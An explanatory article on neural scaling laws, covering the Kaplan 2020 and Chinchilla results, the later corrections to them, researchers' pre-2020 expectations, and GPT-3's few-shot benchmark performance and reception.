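# Neural scaling laws, GPT-3 and the change in expectations of AI progress

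## What did researchers expect of AI before 2020, and what is a scaling law?

Neural scaling laws are formulas that predict how well a neural network will perform from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. They became widely known in 2020. That January, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the prediction error of language models fell along a smooth curve as all three quantities grew. In May OpenAI, where most of them worked, announced GPT-3, a language model over a hundred times larger than its predecessor GPT-2. GPT-3's prediction error stayed on the curve, and the model could pick up new tasks from a few examples.

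Before 2020, the typical machine-learning researcher expected human-level AI around 2060, and many thought it would require new algorithms and ever more hand-labelled data. A small group already suspected that greatly scaling up existing methods would produce most of the progress needed.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. During training, the network processes real text, and a program checks the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The program then adjusts the network's parameters, the changeable numbers inside it, to make that probability slightly higher. Developers repeat this step over billions of tokens. Nobody has to label the right answers, because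 the text already contains them.

The measure of success is the loss, the model's average error at predicting the next token. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, measured in nats. It is zero if the model gave the token a probability of 1, 0.69 nats for a probability of one half, and 6.9 nats for one in a thousand. A network that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. A loss of 3 nats means a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero because the next word a person writes is never fully predictable.

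Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at about six operations per parameter per token, with two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments to the parameters. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters and their full training text had about 23 billion tokens, so one pass through the text takes roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Researchers often give such figures in petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The single pass would take about 2.4 petaflop/s-days.

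### Why a power law is a straight line

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. In the invented numbers below, each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 0.84. Kaplan and colleagues measured a similar slope, with each doubling of the parameters cutting the loss by about 5%.

| Parameters | Loss (nats) | Logarithm of parameters | Logarithm of loss |
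|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.00 | 6 | 0.699 |
| 10 million | 4.20 | 7 | 0.623 |
| 100 million | 3.53 | 8 | 0.548 |
| 1 billion | 2.96 | 9 | 0.472 |
| 10 billion | 2.49 | 10 | 0.396 |

The steps in the second column shrink from row to row, but those in the last two columns, which are base-10 logarithms, stay about the same size. The logarithm of the number of parameters rises by 1 per row and the logarithm of the loss falls by about 0.076, so the points form a straight line on a graph. If loss = *a* × *N*^(−*b*), where *N* is the number of parameters, then log(loss) = log(*a*) − *b* × log(*N*). The exponent *b* sets how steeply the line falls, and *a* sets its height.

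The first tenfold increase in model size in the table lowers the loss by 0.80 nats and the last by only 0.47, so the returns diminish, but they do so predictably. A laboratory can train a few small, cheap models, fit the line, and use it to predict the loss of a larger model before paying to train it. A scaling law is a fitted formula of this kind, justified by how well it fits the data. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Dario Amodei, who helped direct the GPT-2 and GPT-3 work at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, was asked why scaling works and answered that "we still don't know." Extending the line beyond the largest model anyone has trained is therefore a bet that whatever produced the trend will continue.

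### What most researchers expected

The best single estimate of what researchers expected just before 2020 comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, mostly in September and October 2019, and analysed 296 responses. In aggregate, the respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The date had barely changed from 2058 in a similar survey in 2016, despite three years of rapid progress in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Among 49 people who answered both surveys, it moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the shift was not statistically significant.

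The predicted date for human-level AI depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who named the year for a given probability gave timelines 57% shorter than those who named the probability for a given year. The changes in narrower forecasts are more informative. In 2016 researchers expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they expected it by 2034. So they had noticed that language models were improving, but they hadn't changed their date for human-level AI.

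Zhang and colleagues asked researchers when advances would come but not what was missing, so the evidence on that is more anecdotal. Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google who entered the field around 2015, described the usual reasoning in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020). Most successes of the time used supervised learning, in which people label each training example by hand. Labelling ten times as much data takes ten times as many people, while making a network ten times bigger does not, so Irpan concluded that labels would be the bottleneck. Learning from unlabelled data seemed right in principle but a waste of time in practice. Irpan quotes a 2017 tweet by the researcher Richard Socher advising anyone stuck on such a problem to "just label some data for a week and train a classifier." In 2015, Irpan guessed that half of the remaining progress towards general intelligence would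 come from compute and half from better algorithms, because the models of the day seemed to lack several things that more compute would not supply.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, describes the prevailing belief more harshly: researchers thought that human-like generalisation needed complicated architectures and fancy algorithms, and this belief drove much of their work. Gwern strongly favours the opposing view, and the field was more divided than this account suggests. The journalist Karen Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, found that half of OpenAI's staff bet on general intelligence arriving within 15 years. Her article described one theory that the necessary techniques already existed and had to be scaled up and assembled, and another that deep learning would not be enough and an entirely new paradigm had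 to replace it. Hao wrote that most researchers fell somewhere in between.

### The people who already bet on scale

Few researchers in the 2010s doubted that bigger networks and more data helped. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) call this "widely believed" in the opening lines of *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. The team, at the Chinese company Baidu, measured the size of the benefit. They took good existing systems for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, divided each training set into nested subsets, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best network for each subset. The work used about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields, error fell as a power law of the amount of data.

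Hestness and colleagues found that better designs lowered the line without making it steeper. Two quite different kinds of language network had almost exactly the same exponent, about 0.066. If that holds in general, a new architecture gives a one-off gain, and the continuing gains come from data and size. The slopes were also much shallower than theory had predicted, and shallowest of all for language. At an exponent of 0.066, halving the loss takes nearly 40,000 times as much text. The team expected every curve to flatten eventually, at a floor of irreducible error, though they had not reached it on any real task.

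The paper didn't convince the field, which is understandable given how much data its formulas called for. Irpan later rearranged one of them and calculated that an image classifier ten times larger would need about 56 times as much data, a discouraging figure for anyone worried about getting enough labelled examples. The paper also tied error mainly to data, whereas *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) predicted error from the size of the data and the size of the model together, for both images and text.

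Amodei had come to a similar view less formally. In the 2023 interview, Amodei recalls joining Baidu to work on speech recognition and seeing "very consistent patterns" when adding layers, training for longer or adding data. Between 2014 and 2017, similar patterns appeared in video games and robotics. Amodei then wrote an internal memo at OpenAI called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and summarised it in 2026 in another Patel interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*. Amodei argued that cleverness and new techniques matter little compared with seven things: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the arithmetic numerically stable. This account is from memory, and its dates are slightly inconsistent. Amodei places the memo in 2017 but also says that GPT-1,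 which OpenAI released in June 2018, had just come out. Amodei also recalls being only about 50% confident in this view in 2019.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) supplied the main evidence on whether anyone would pay for the necessary scale. It estimated the compute used for well-known results, either by counting operations or by multiplying the number of processors by the training time. For AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to the game-playing system AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have given a 7-fold increase.

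That trend measures how much computing power laboratories used, and gives little indication of what they gained from it. OpenAI hand-picked the results, aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, and attributed most of the growth to researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Within two months, Carey (2018) replied in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at such a rate would soon become unaffordable. Later growth was slower, as Carey's argument suggested, but still enormous. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the later growth of the largest training runs at a factor of four to five a year, compared with roughly ten in the 2018 analysis.

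Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), made the best-known argument for relying on compute in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while, until general methods that exploit cheaper computation overtake them. He named two such methods, search and learning. The essay contains no scaling curves and doesn't mention language models.

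GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, made language models part of the debate over what to expect of AI. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had upvoted. Amodei credits the breadth of that text for GPT-2's ability to attempt tasks it hadn't been trained to do. Earlier models had learned from narrow collections of text and did poorly outside them. GPT-2 could continue a list of house sizes and prices with a crude estimate, and it could also attempt translation, though it did so badly. Observers in 2019 could reasonably disagree about how impressive this was.

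### Three claims under one name

The view that enlarging simple networks, along with their data and compute, is the main route to general intelligence goes by the name Gwern used, the scaling hypothesis. In practice people use the phrase for any of three claims:

- A model's loss keeps falling, predictably, as its parameters, data and training compute grow.
- Useful abilities follow from lower loss.
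- Scale is enough for general intelligence.

Hestness and colleagues had good evidence that error falls predictably as training data increases, over a range of a few hundredfold or so. They did not try to show what a language model with a lower loss would be able to do, which needs separate evidence.

A model can gain an ability while its average loss barely changes. Suppose one token in every ten thousand is the answer to an addition problem. If a model goes from giving those answers a probability of one in a thousand to near certainty, it has learned to add, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0007 nats, too little to notice on a graph. Amodei, a strong proponent of scaling, accepts that specific abilities are harder to predict than loss. In the 2023 interview, he compares loss to the climate, which forecasters can predict on average, and a specific ability such as arithmetic or coding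 to the weather on a particular day.

Several prominent researchers accept that loss falls with scale and that abilities follow, but still doubt that scale is enough. The AI news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), reports that scaling continues to improve models, but that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers it a dead end for human-level AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Sutton seems to share these doubts. As Patel paraphrases the objection, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet.

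Part of this disagreement is about what counts as scale. Amodei's list of seven factors included the breadth of the data and the choice of objective, and he regards today's heavy use of reinforcement learning on top of text prediction as an application of the 2017 hypothesis. Someone who took the hypothesis to mean "train a bigger text predictor" could fairly call this a new method and count it as evidence that bigger text predictors were not enough.

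## What did the 2020 scaling-law papers measure?

The best-known evidence that loss falls predictably with scale comes from experiments that Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-2, which can draw directly on every earlier token in a passage when predicting the next one. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They trained them on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, taken from an enlarged version of GPT-2's collection of web pages.

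### How the experiments worked

To measure the effect of one variable, a researcher has to keep the other two from limiting the model. Kaplan and colleagues measured the effect of size by training networks of many sizes on the full text until the loss had almost stopped falling. They measured the effect of data by training one fairly large network on fixed portions of the text, ending each run when the loss on text reserved for testing stopped improving. For compute, they found which of their models reached the lowest loss at each budget.

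Most of the runs had 250,000 updates, each using 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. That comes to 131 billion tokens, or about six passes through the full text. These runs also shared a schedule for the learning rate, the size of the adjustment made at each update. The rate rose briefly and then shrank towards zero. Later researchers questioned this uniform schedule.

The team also varied the shape of the networks while keeping their size fixed, and found that shape hardly affected the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. The basic design mattered more, since an older type of network, the LSTM, predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as a transformer did but fell behind on later ones. When the team tested the transformers on books and Wikipedia, which they hadn't trained on, the loss was a little higher than on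 the kind of text they had trained on, but the two fell in parallel as the models grew.

Every language model contains a table that converts each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of their parameter and compute counts, which turned out to be important. They did so because the points then fell on a much cleaner line.

### What the exponents mean

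The team fitted a separate power law for each variable. The last two columns below follow from the exponents.

| What grows | Fitted loss, in nats per token | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens, *D* | (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
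| Compute, *C*, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050 | 11% | about 1 million times |

The large constant in each formula is the value at which the predicted loss would be 1 nat. These constants depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning. The compute law assumes the best model size for each budget and includes a correction for the number of tokens processed per update. Kaplan and colleagues reported that these relations held over a factor of a million in parameters, a hundred million in compute and somewhat more than a hundred in data.

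Ten times the compute reduces the loss to 89% of its previous value, because 10^−0.050 is 0.89. Halving the loss takes about 1.05 million times the compute, which is 2^(1/0.050), or 2²⁰. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 nats at 1 petaflop/s-day, then 2.37, 2.11, 1.88 and 1.68 nats after successive tenfold increases in compute. A loss of 2.66 nats is equivalent to choosing among 14 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.68 nats to choosing among 5.

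People who expect a lot from scale and people who expect little can both cite the same exponent. The trend held across eight powers of ten in compute, but each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before, and the gain shrinks from 0.29 nats on the first step to 0.20 on the fourth. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that power laws imply diminishing returns.

The disagreement is about things the exponent doesn't measure, such as how fast compute budgets grow and how much more a model can do when its loss falls by a tenth. Even a millionfold increase in compute takes six years at the tenfold annual growth in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, and nine or ten years at the later rate of four- or fivefold a year.

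The millionfold figure also assumes the loss has no floor. Kaplan and colleagues knew their lines had to flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of flattening in their data, so they left a floor out of their formulas.

### The advice to build bigger models, and a contradiction

Kaplan and colleagues then worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. They found that the best model size grew with compute, *C*, as *C*^0.73, and the amount of text as only *C*^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger and use about twice as much text.

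This was partly because larger models learned more from each token. A developer could therefore train a very large model and stop early, at about 10% above its eventual loss. The team calculated that this model would have 2.7 times as many parameters as a smaller one trained almost to its limit, which was the usual practice, but would reach the same loss with 65% less compute. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

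"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also found that its laws could not all hold at much larger scale. If the amount of training text grows only as about *C*^0.26, where *C* is training compute, the data law lets the loss fall no faster than *C*^(−0.025), since 0.095 × 0.26 is about 0.025, but the compute law has it falling as *C*^(−0.050). On a logarithmic graph these are straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross, and beyond the crossing the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

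Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the crossing would occur at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They warned that these values could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and that the laws must break down at or before that point. They also speculated that the crossing might mark where transformers have extracted all the reliable information in text. GPT-3, announced four months later, used roughly a third of the compute they estimated for the crossing.

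### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020, much of the same team tested whether the laws applied only to language. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to predict the next piece of an image, a video, a captioned picture or an answer to a computer-generated mathematics problem. In each domain the loss followed a power law plus a constant. The constant is the irreducible loss, and the power law describes the part that the model can still learn.

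The clearest results came from a toy problem, modeling images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The irreducible loss was about 602 nats per image, and models with around a billion parameters came within a few nats of it. The power law still fitted this close to the irreducible loss, which is better evidence for its form than a trend that stops far above it. For language, results from even the largest models weren't enough to estimate the irreducible loss meaningfully.

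The exponents for compute were 0.19 for the smallest images, 0.10 for images of 32 by 32 pixels, 0.14 for video and 0.17 for mathematics. Comparing these with the much lower 0.05 for language is misleading, because they describe how fast the gap between a model's loss and its floor shrinks, whereas the language exponent describes how fast the whole loss shrinks.

In the mathematics experiments, larger models did better on problems harder than those they had trained on, but only because they had a lower loss on the training problems. When Henighan and colleagues compared models of different sizes with the same training loss, the models did about equally well on the harder problems.

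In every domain the best model size grew as roughly *C*^0.7, which surprised the team and seemed to confirm the advice to favour large models. The confirmation was weaker than it seemed because many of the same people had done both studies, and they again left embeddings out of their parameter counts. The team also found the same contradiction between the compute and data laws with small images. They suggested that the compute curve would eventually bend to meet the data curve, and that the best balance between model size and data might then change.

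### How Chinchilla changed the balance

The balance did turn out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best balance by three methods:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for several different lengths of time, and recorded which had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
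- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. The loss formed a valley, and they located the bottom.
- They fitted a single formula to all the final losses, *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β, where *E* is the floor and the other terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data.

The three estimates of the exponent for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text.

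DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in 4. Because it was smaller, it also took less compute to run.

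This comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a better method for updating its parameters, and the team had only these two comparable runs at large scale. A smaller test is easier to interpret. At 10²¹ operations, about a six-hundredth of Gopher's compute, the team trained a model with 4.7 billion parameters, roughly the size Kaplan's law recommended, and one with 2.8 billion, roughly the size their own law recommended. The smaller model had the lower final loss.

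The correction also contained errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the third method in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published graph by reading each loss from the colour of its point. The published formula fitted those points badly. It also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model at Chinchilla's scale, while Chinchilla had used 20.

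The published margins of error were also far too small. Hoffmann and colleagues had given a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent, but Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. The original team had probably done fewer than 500. One of its lead authors confirmed that the margins were too small because the fitting program had averaged the errors instead of summing them, and so stopped too early. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the published formula even worse.

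The refitted formula is

*L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2,085/*D*^0.366.

It gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods and with the model DeepMind built. So the replication found mistakes in the formula but supported the main recommendation.

### Why the first estimate was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues offered two explanations for why their result differed from Kaplan's. Kaplan's uniform learning-rate schedule suited long runs, so short runs performed worse than they could have, and the results understated what a model could achieve with less text. Kaplan's models were also mostly small, and the best balance between model size and amount of text seemed to shift slightly as models grew.

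Pearce and Song (2024) found in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that most of the gap came from leaving out the embeddings at small scale. One of Kaplan's small networks had 2 layers of width 128, which makes about 0.4 million parameters without embeddings and 7 million with them. A network with GPT-2's shape has about 1.5 billion either way. The larger network is therefore 3,750 times the size of the smaller one by Kaplan's count but only about 220 times by the full count, so leaving out the embeddings makes the best size seem to grow faster than it does.

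To test this, Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, restricted it to the model sizes Kaplan had studied, and removed the embeddings from the parameter counts. The exponent rose from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted the embeddings and 0.74 when they didn't. Changing the learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed as an explanation, made much less difference. Another 2024 study, by Porian and colleagues, reran Kaplan's experiments on a larger scale. According to Pearce and Song, it also found that the counting method mattered most, followed by a warm-up period that was too long for small models and incomplete tuning of the training settings.

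Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters out of their count of model size because this gave a straighter line. That is a little uncomfortable, because over the range they studied, the relation between compute and the best model size, counted this way, looks like a power law but isn't one.

### What the 2020 laws are worth as evidence

A formula can predict the loss well and still be wrong about the best balance between model size and training data, because the loss changes very little near that balance. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed this. By their formula, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

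The refitted Chinchilla formula can be used to estimate how much the mistake raised Gopher's loss. In the formula, Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 nats and its limited data adds 0.13, for a total loss of 2.00. For Chinchilla, each adds about 0.08, for a total of 1.97. The difference is less than 0.03 nats, but most of the loss is a floor that neither a larger model nor more data can reduce. By the same formula, a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher with less than half the compute.

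The error led laboratories that followed the advice to waste compute, but it did little to weaken the forecast that loss would keep falling as compute grew. If anything, it made the forecast too cautious, since developers could get more from each unit of compute than they were getting. The new balance also nearly removes the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had found. If text grows as *C*^0.5, the data law predicts that loss falls as *C*^(−0.048), close to the compute law's *C*^(−0.050).

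Kaplan's crossing point paired a trillion parameters with about a trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of that size should be trained on 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 216 trillion. These estimates shifted much of the doubt about future scaling from the supply of chips to the supply of good text.

Allowing for a floor also changes how steep the diminishing returns look. Pearce and Song calculate that the part of the loss above the floor falls as *C*^(−0.155) with the original Chinchilla formula and *C*^(−0.178) with the refitted one. Halving that part takes roughly 50 to 90 times the compute, whereas halving the whole loss under Kaplan's law takes a million times the compute. Both kinds of curve can fit the losses of the same small models. When Pearce and Song simulated losses from the Chinchilla formula over Kaplan's range and fitted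 a curve with no floor, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, fairly close to the 0.057 Kaplan found before correcting for the number of tokens per update.

The 2020 papers were strong evidence that loss would keep falling as models grew some way beyond the largest of the time. They were much weaker evidence for anything calculated from the fitted constants, such as the best model size or the point where progress would stop.

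### Why the laws might hold

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws, and that this made it hard to know when to trust the laws. Theorists have since proposed several mechanisms to explain them.

One explanation supposes that the data vary in *d* independent ways and that a network divides the range of possibilities into small regions and approximates each one separately. Making the regions half as wide takes 2^*d* times as many. The error then falls as a power of the network's size, with an exponent proportional to 1/*d*. Henighan and colleagues cite an early theory of this kind. Such a theory would explain why the error falls so slowly for language, which varies in very many ways.

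The other theory assumes that data contain a huge number of patterns, a few common and most rare. If a network learns the most useful patterns first, its remaining error is the total error from the patterns it hasn't learned yet. If the usefulness of the patterns declines as a power law, so does the remaining error. In one version of this theory, the patterns are separate skills that the network learns abruptly, one at a time, but the average loss still falls smoothly because there are so many skills.

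Both mechanisms produce a power law, but deriving the correct exponent from theory is harder. Hoffmann and colleagues note that theory for simple two-layer networks suggests an exponent of 0.5 for the size penalty, but they measured 0.34. Zhao (2026) covers explanations of the second kind in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, but cautions that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without fully explaining what causes it.

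Researchers haven't settled the formula either. In the Chinchilla formula, model size and data contribute separate penalties that are added together. In Kaplan's joint formula, they are inside one bracket, so the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. *Skaling* (2026) combines this feature with Chinchilla's exponents. On one large set of training runs, the combined formula cut the error in predictions for larger models from 1.48 to 0.47. For predictions far beyond the fitted runs, the error only fell from 2.46 to 2.32, and a modified Chinchilla fit did better, at 0.79. With a different selection of the same runs, the combined formula did better, with an error of 1.57 against 7.84 for the modified Chinchilla fit.

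## What could GPT-3 do, and how was it received?

In May 2020 OpenAI tested the scaling laws on a model far larger than any that Kaplan and colleagues had trained. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described eight language models in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and named the largest, which had 175 billion parameters, GPT-3. Researchers could compare its loss with the curve that the scaling laws had forecast, and its output provided demonstrations, from arithmetic to news articles. Outsiders added many more that summer, and most of the public argument was about the demonstrations.

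### Eight models and one curve

The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and had almost the same design as GPT-2. Each trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text. About 60% came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 22% from an enlarged version of GPT-2's collection, and the rest from books and Wikipedia. Because the text was the same, differences between the models mostly reflect their size and the compute it requires. Training took 2.6 petaflop/s-days for the smallest model and 3,640 for the largest. By the Chinchilla estimates published two years later, GPT-3 trained on far too little text for its size, with fewer than 2 tokens per parameter instead of 20.

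Brown and colleagues fitted the lowest loss reached at each level of compute with

loss = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048),

where the loss is in nats per token and *C* is compute in petaflop/s-days. The formula gives 1.97 nats at the compute of the 13-billion-parameter model, the second largest. For GPT-3, 3,640^(−0.048) is 0.675, so the formula gives 1.73 nats. GPT-3 came close to this. The team had extended the trend by two powers of ten and saw "only a slight (if any) departure" from the power law.

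The January formula was more of a forecast than a line fitted to a paper's own results. At GPT-3's compute, it gives a loss of 1.76 nats, though for a somewhat different collection of text. The scaling laws passed a test they could have failed, but the test covered only one model, and that model was below the scale by which Kaplan and colleagues expected the laws to break down.

GPT-3's loss was roughly a quarter lower than GPT-2's, at 1.73 nats compared with about 2.3. Gwern calculated that the loss had halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats.

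### Learning a task from the prompt

The usual way to get a language model to do a particular task was fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples and so changing its parameters. These were the labels that Irpan had expected to hold the field back. Brown and colleagues did no fine-tuning. They put a few examples in the prompt, the text that the model is asked to continue. For a task in which the model has to remove stray symbols from a word, a short prompt might be:

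```
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
g/a!r.d e!n = garden
w.i n/t!e.r =
```

The first line is an example from the paper and the other two are invented. The model processes all three lines as one passage and predicts the next token, as it did in training. If it has picked up the pattern, it gives "winter" most of the probability. A program adds the chosen token to the passage, runs the model again, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The parameters don't change during this process, so nothing carries over to the next prompt.

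This is called few-shot learning. The team usually gave 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the 2,048 tokens the model could process at once. They also tested the models with one example, and with only an instruction, which they called zero-shot. On the symbol task, GPT-3 recovered 8% of words with no example, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. With a hundred examples, the 13-billion-parameter model recovered 27% and the smallest model 0.1%. On many tasks, larger models improved more when given the same examples.

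It is less clear whether this counts as learning. The symbol puzzles are unlikely to have appeared in the training text, so GPT-3 probably learned that task from the prompt. But it must have learned to translate during pretraining, so the translation examples only showed which of its skills to use. Brown and colleagues said they didn't know where most tasks fell between these extremes.

### Where size mattered

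The two largest models differed most on arithmetic. The team generated 2,000 random problems of each kind and put 50 solved examples in the prompt.

| Problem | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | about half right | 100% |
| 2-digit subtraction | about half right | 98.9% |
| 3-digit addition | under 10% | 80.2% |
| 3-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
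| 4-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 25–26% |
| 5-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 9–10% |
| 2-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |

Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 could have memorised the answers to the 3-digit arithmetic problems by searching for the problems in its training text. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of GPT-3's mistakes were also the kind a person makes, such as failing to carry a 1.

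No one could have predicted this from the smooth loss curve. But the experiment had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so it can't distinguish a sudden jump from a steep climb. The model size at which the jump appeared also depended on the prompt. With one solved example instead of 50, the 13-billion-parameter model got 73% of 2-digit additions right, while the next model down, with 6.7 billion parameters, got only 20%. Researchers later argued at length about whether such jumps are real.

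Question answering improved much more evenly. On OpenBookQA, which consists of multiple-choice science questions, few-shot scores rose from 37% for the smallest of the eight models to 65% for the largest, with one slight dip along the way. The last step, a thirteenfold increase in size, added less than 5 points. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, accuracy also rose smoothly with size, and GPT-3 reached 71.2% without looking anything up. The best fine-tuned model under the same restriction had scored 60.5%.

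GPT-3's result on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage when that word makes sense only in context, contradicted a published forecast. Earlier in 2020, Bisk and colleagues had noted that a recent doubling of model size improved the record by only 1.5%, and argued that enlarging hardware and data by orders of magnitude was not the way forward. GPT-3 raised the record from 68% to 86.4%. Part of the gain came from the prompt, whose fill-in-the-blank examples showed that the answer was exactly one word, though the same format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points.

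### Where GPT-3 did badly

GPT-3 was poor at comparing two pieces of text. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the task, but none helped. In natural language inference, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the hardest round of a deliberately difficult set of these problems, GPT-3 scored 40% against a record of 48%, while the smaller models scored around 33%, which is chance. On reading questions from school English exams, GPT-3 scored 47% against a record of 90%.

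The team suggested that GPT-3 did poorly on some tasks because it processes text only from left to right. Several of these tasks involve looking back and comparing, and other designs of the time used the words on both sides. If that is right, the failures reflect a flaw in this kind of model and are weaker evidence about the returns to size. The prompt may also have contributed. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper later reported that Matt Brockman had closed half the gap on the word-meaning test just by rewriting the prompt.

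Some of the good scores also needed checking, because a bug in OpenAI's filter had left parts of several test sets in the training text. Retraining would have cost too much, so the team rescored GPT-3 on only the questions that had no overlap with that text. Most scores hardly changed. The team marked two benchmarks as doubtful and dropped several others that appeared almost in full in the training text.

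People often used a graph of average accuracy on 42 benchmarks to summarize performance across tasks. Average accuracy rises with model size, and rises faster when the prompt contains examples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduced the graph to show the effect of scale. Brown and colleagues had warned against treating this average as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark.

### Could people recognise its news stories?

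The team also measured how well people could spot GPT-3's writing. They gave the models 25 headlines and subtitles from a news website, with three real articles in the prompt, and had them write an article of about 200 words for each. A program chose which outputs to use, so nobody could pick the best ones. About 80 Americans per model then judged whether each article was written by a person or a machine.

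Participants judged whether articles were written by a person or a model, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy. They were right 86% of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model, 76% for the smallest of the eight models, 55% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 52% for GPT-3. For GPT-3 articles of about 500 words, the figure was also 52%.

A typical reader could not tell GPT-3's short news stories from real ones. The test did not measure whether the stories were true, and GPT-3 had no access to the events in the headlines. Accuracy varied a lot between articles. Only 12% of judgements were right about a story on a split in the United Methodist Church, but 61% were right about one on a film star's dinner jacket, which starts to repeat itself.

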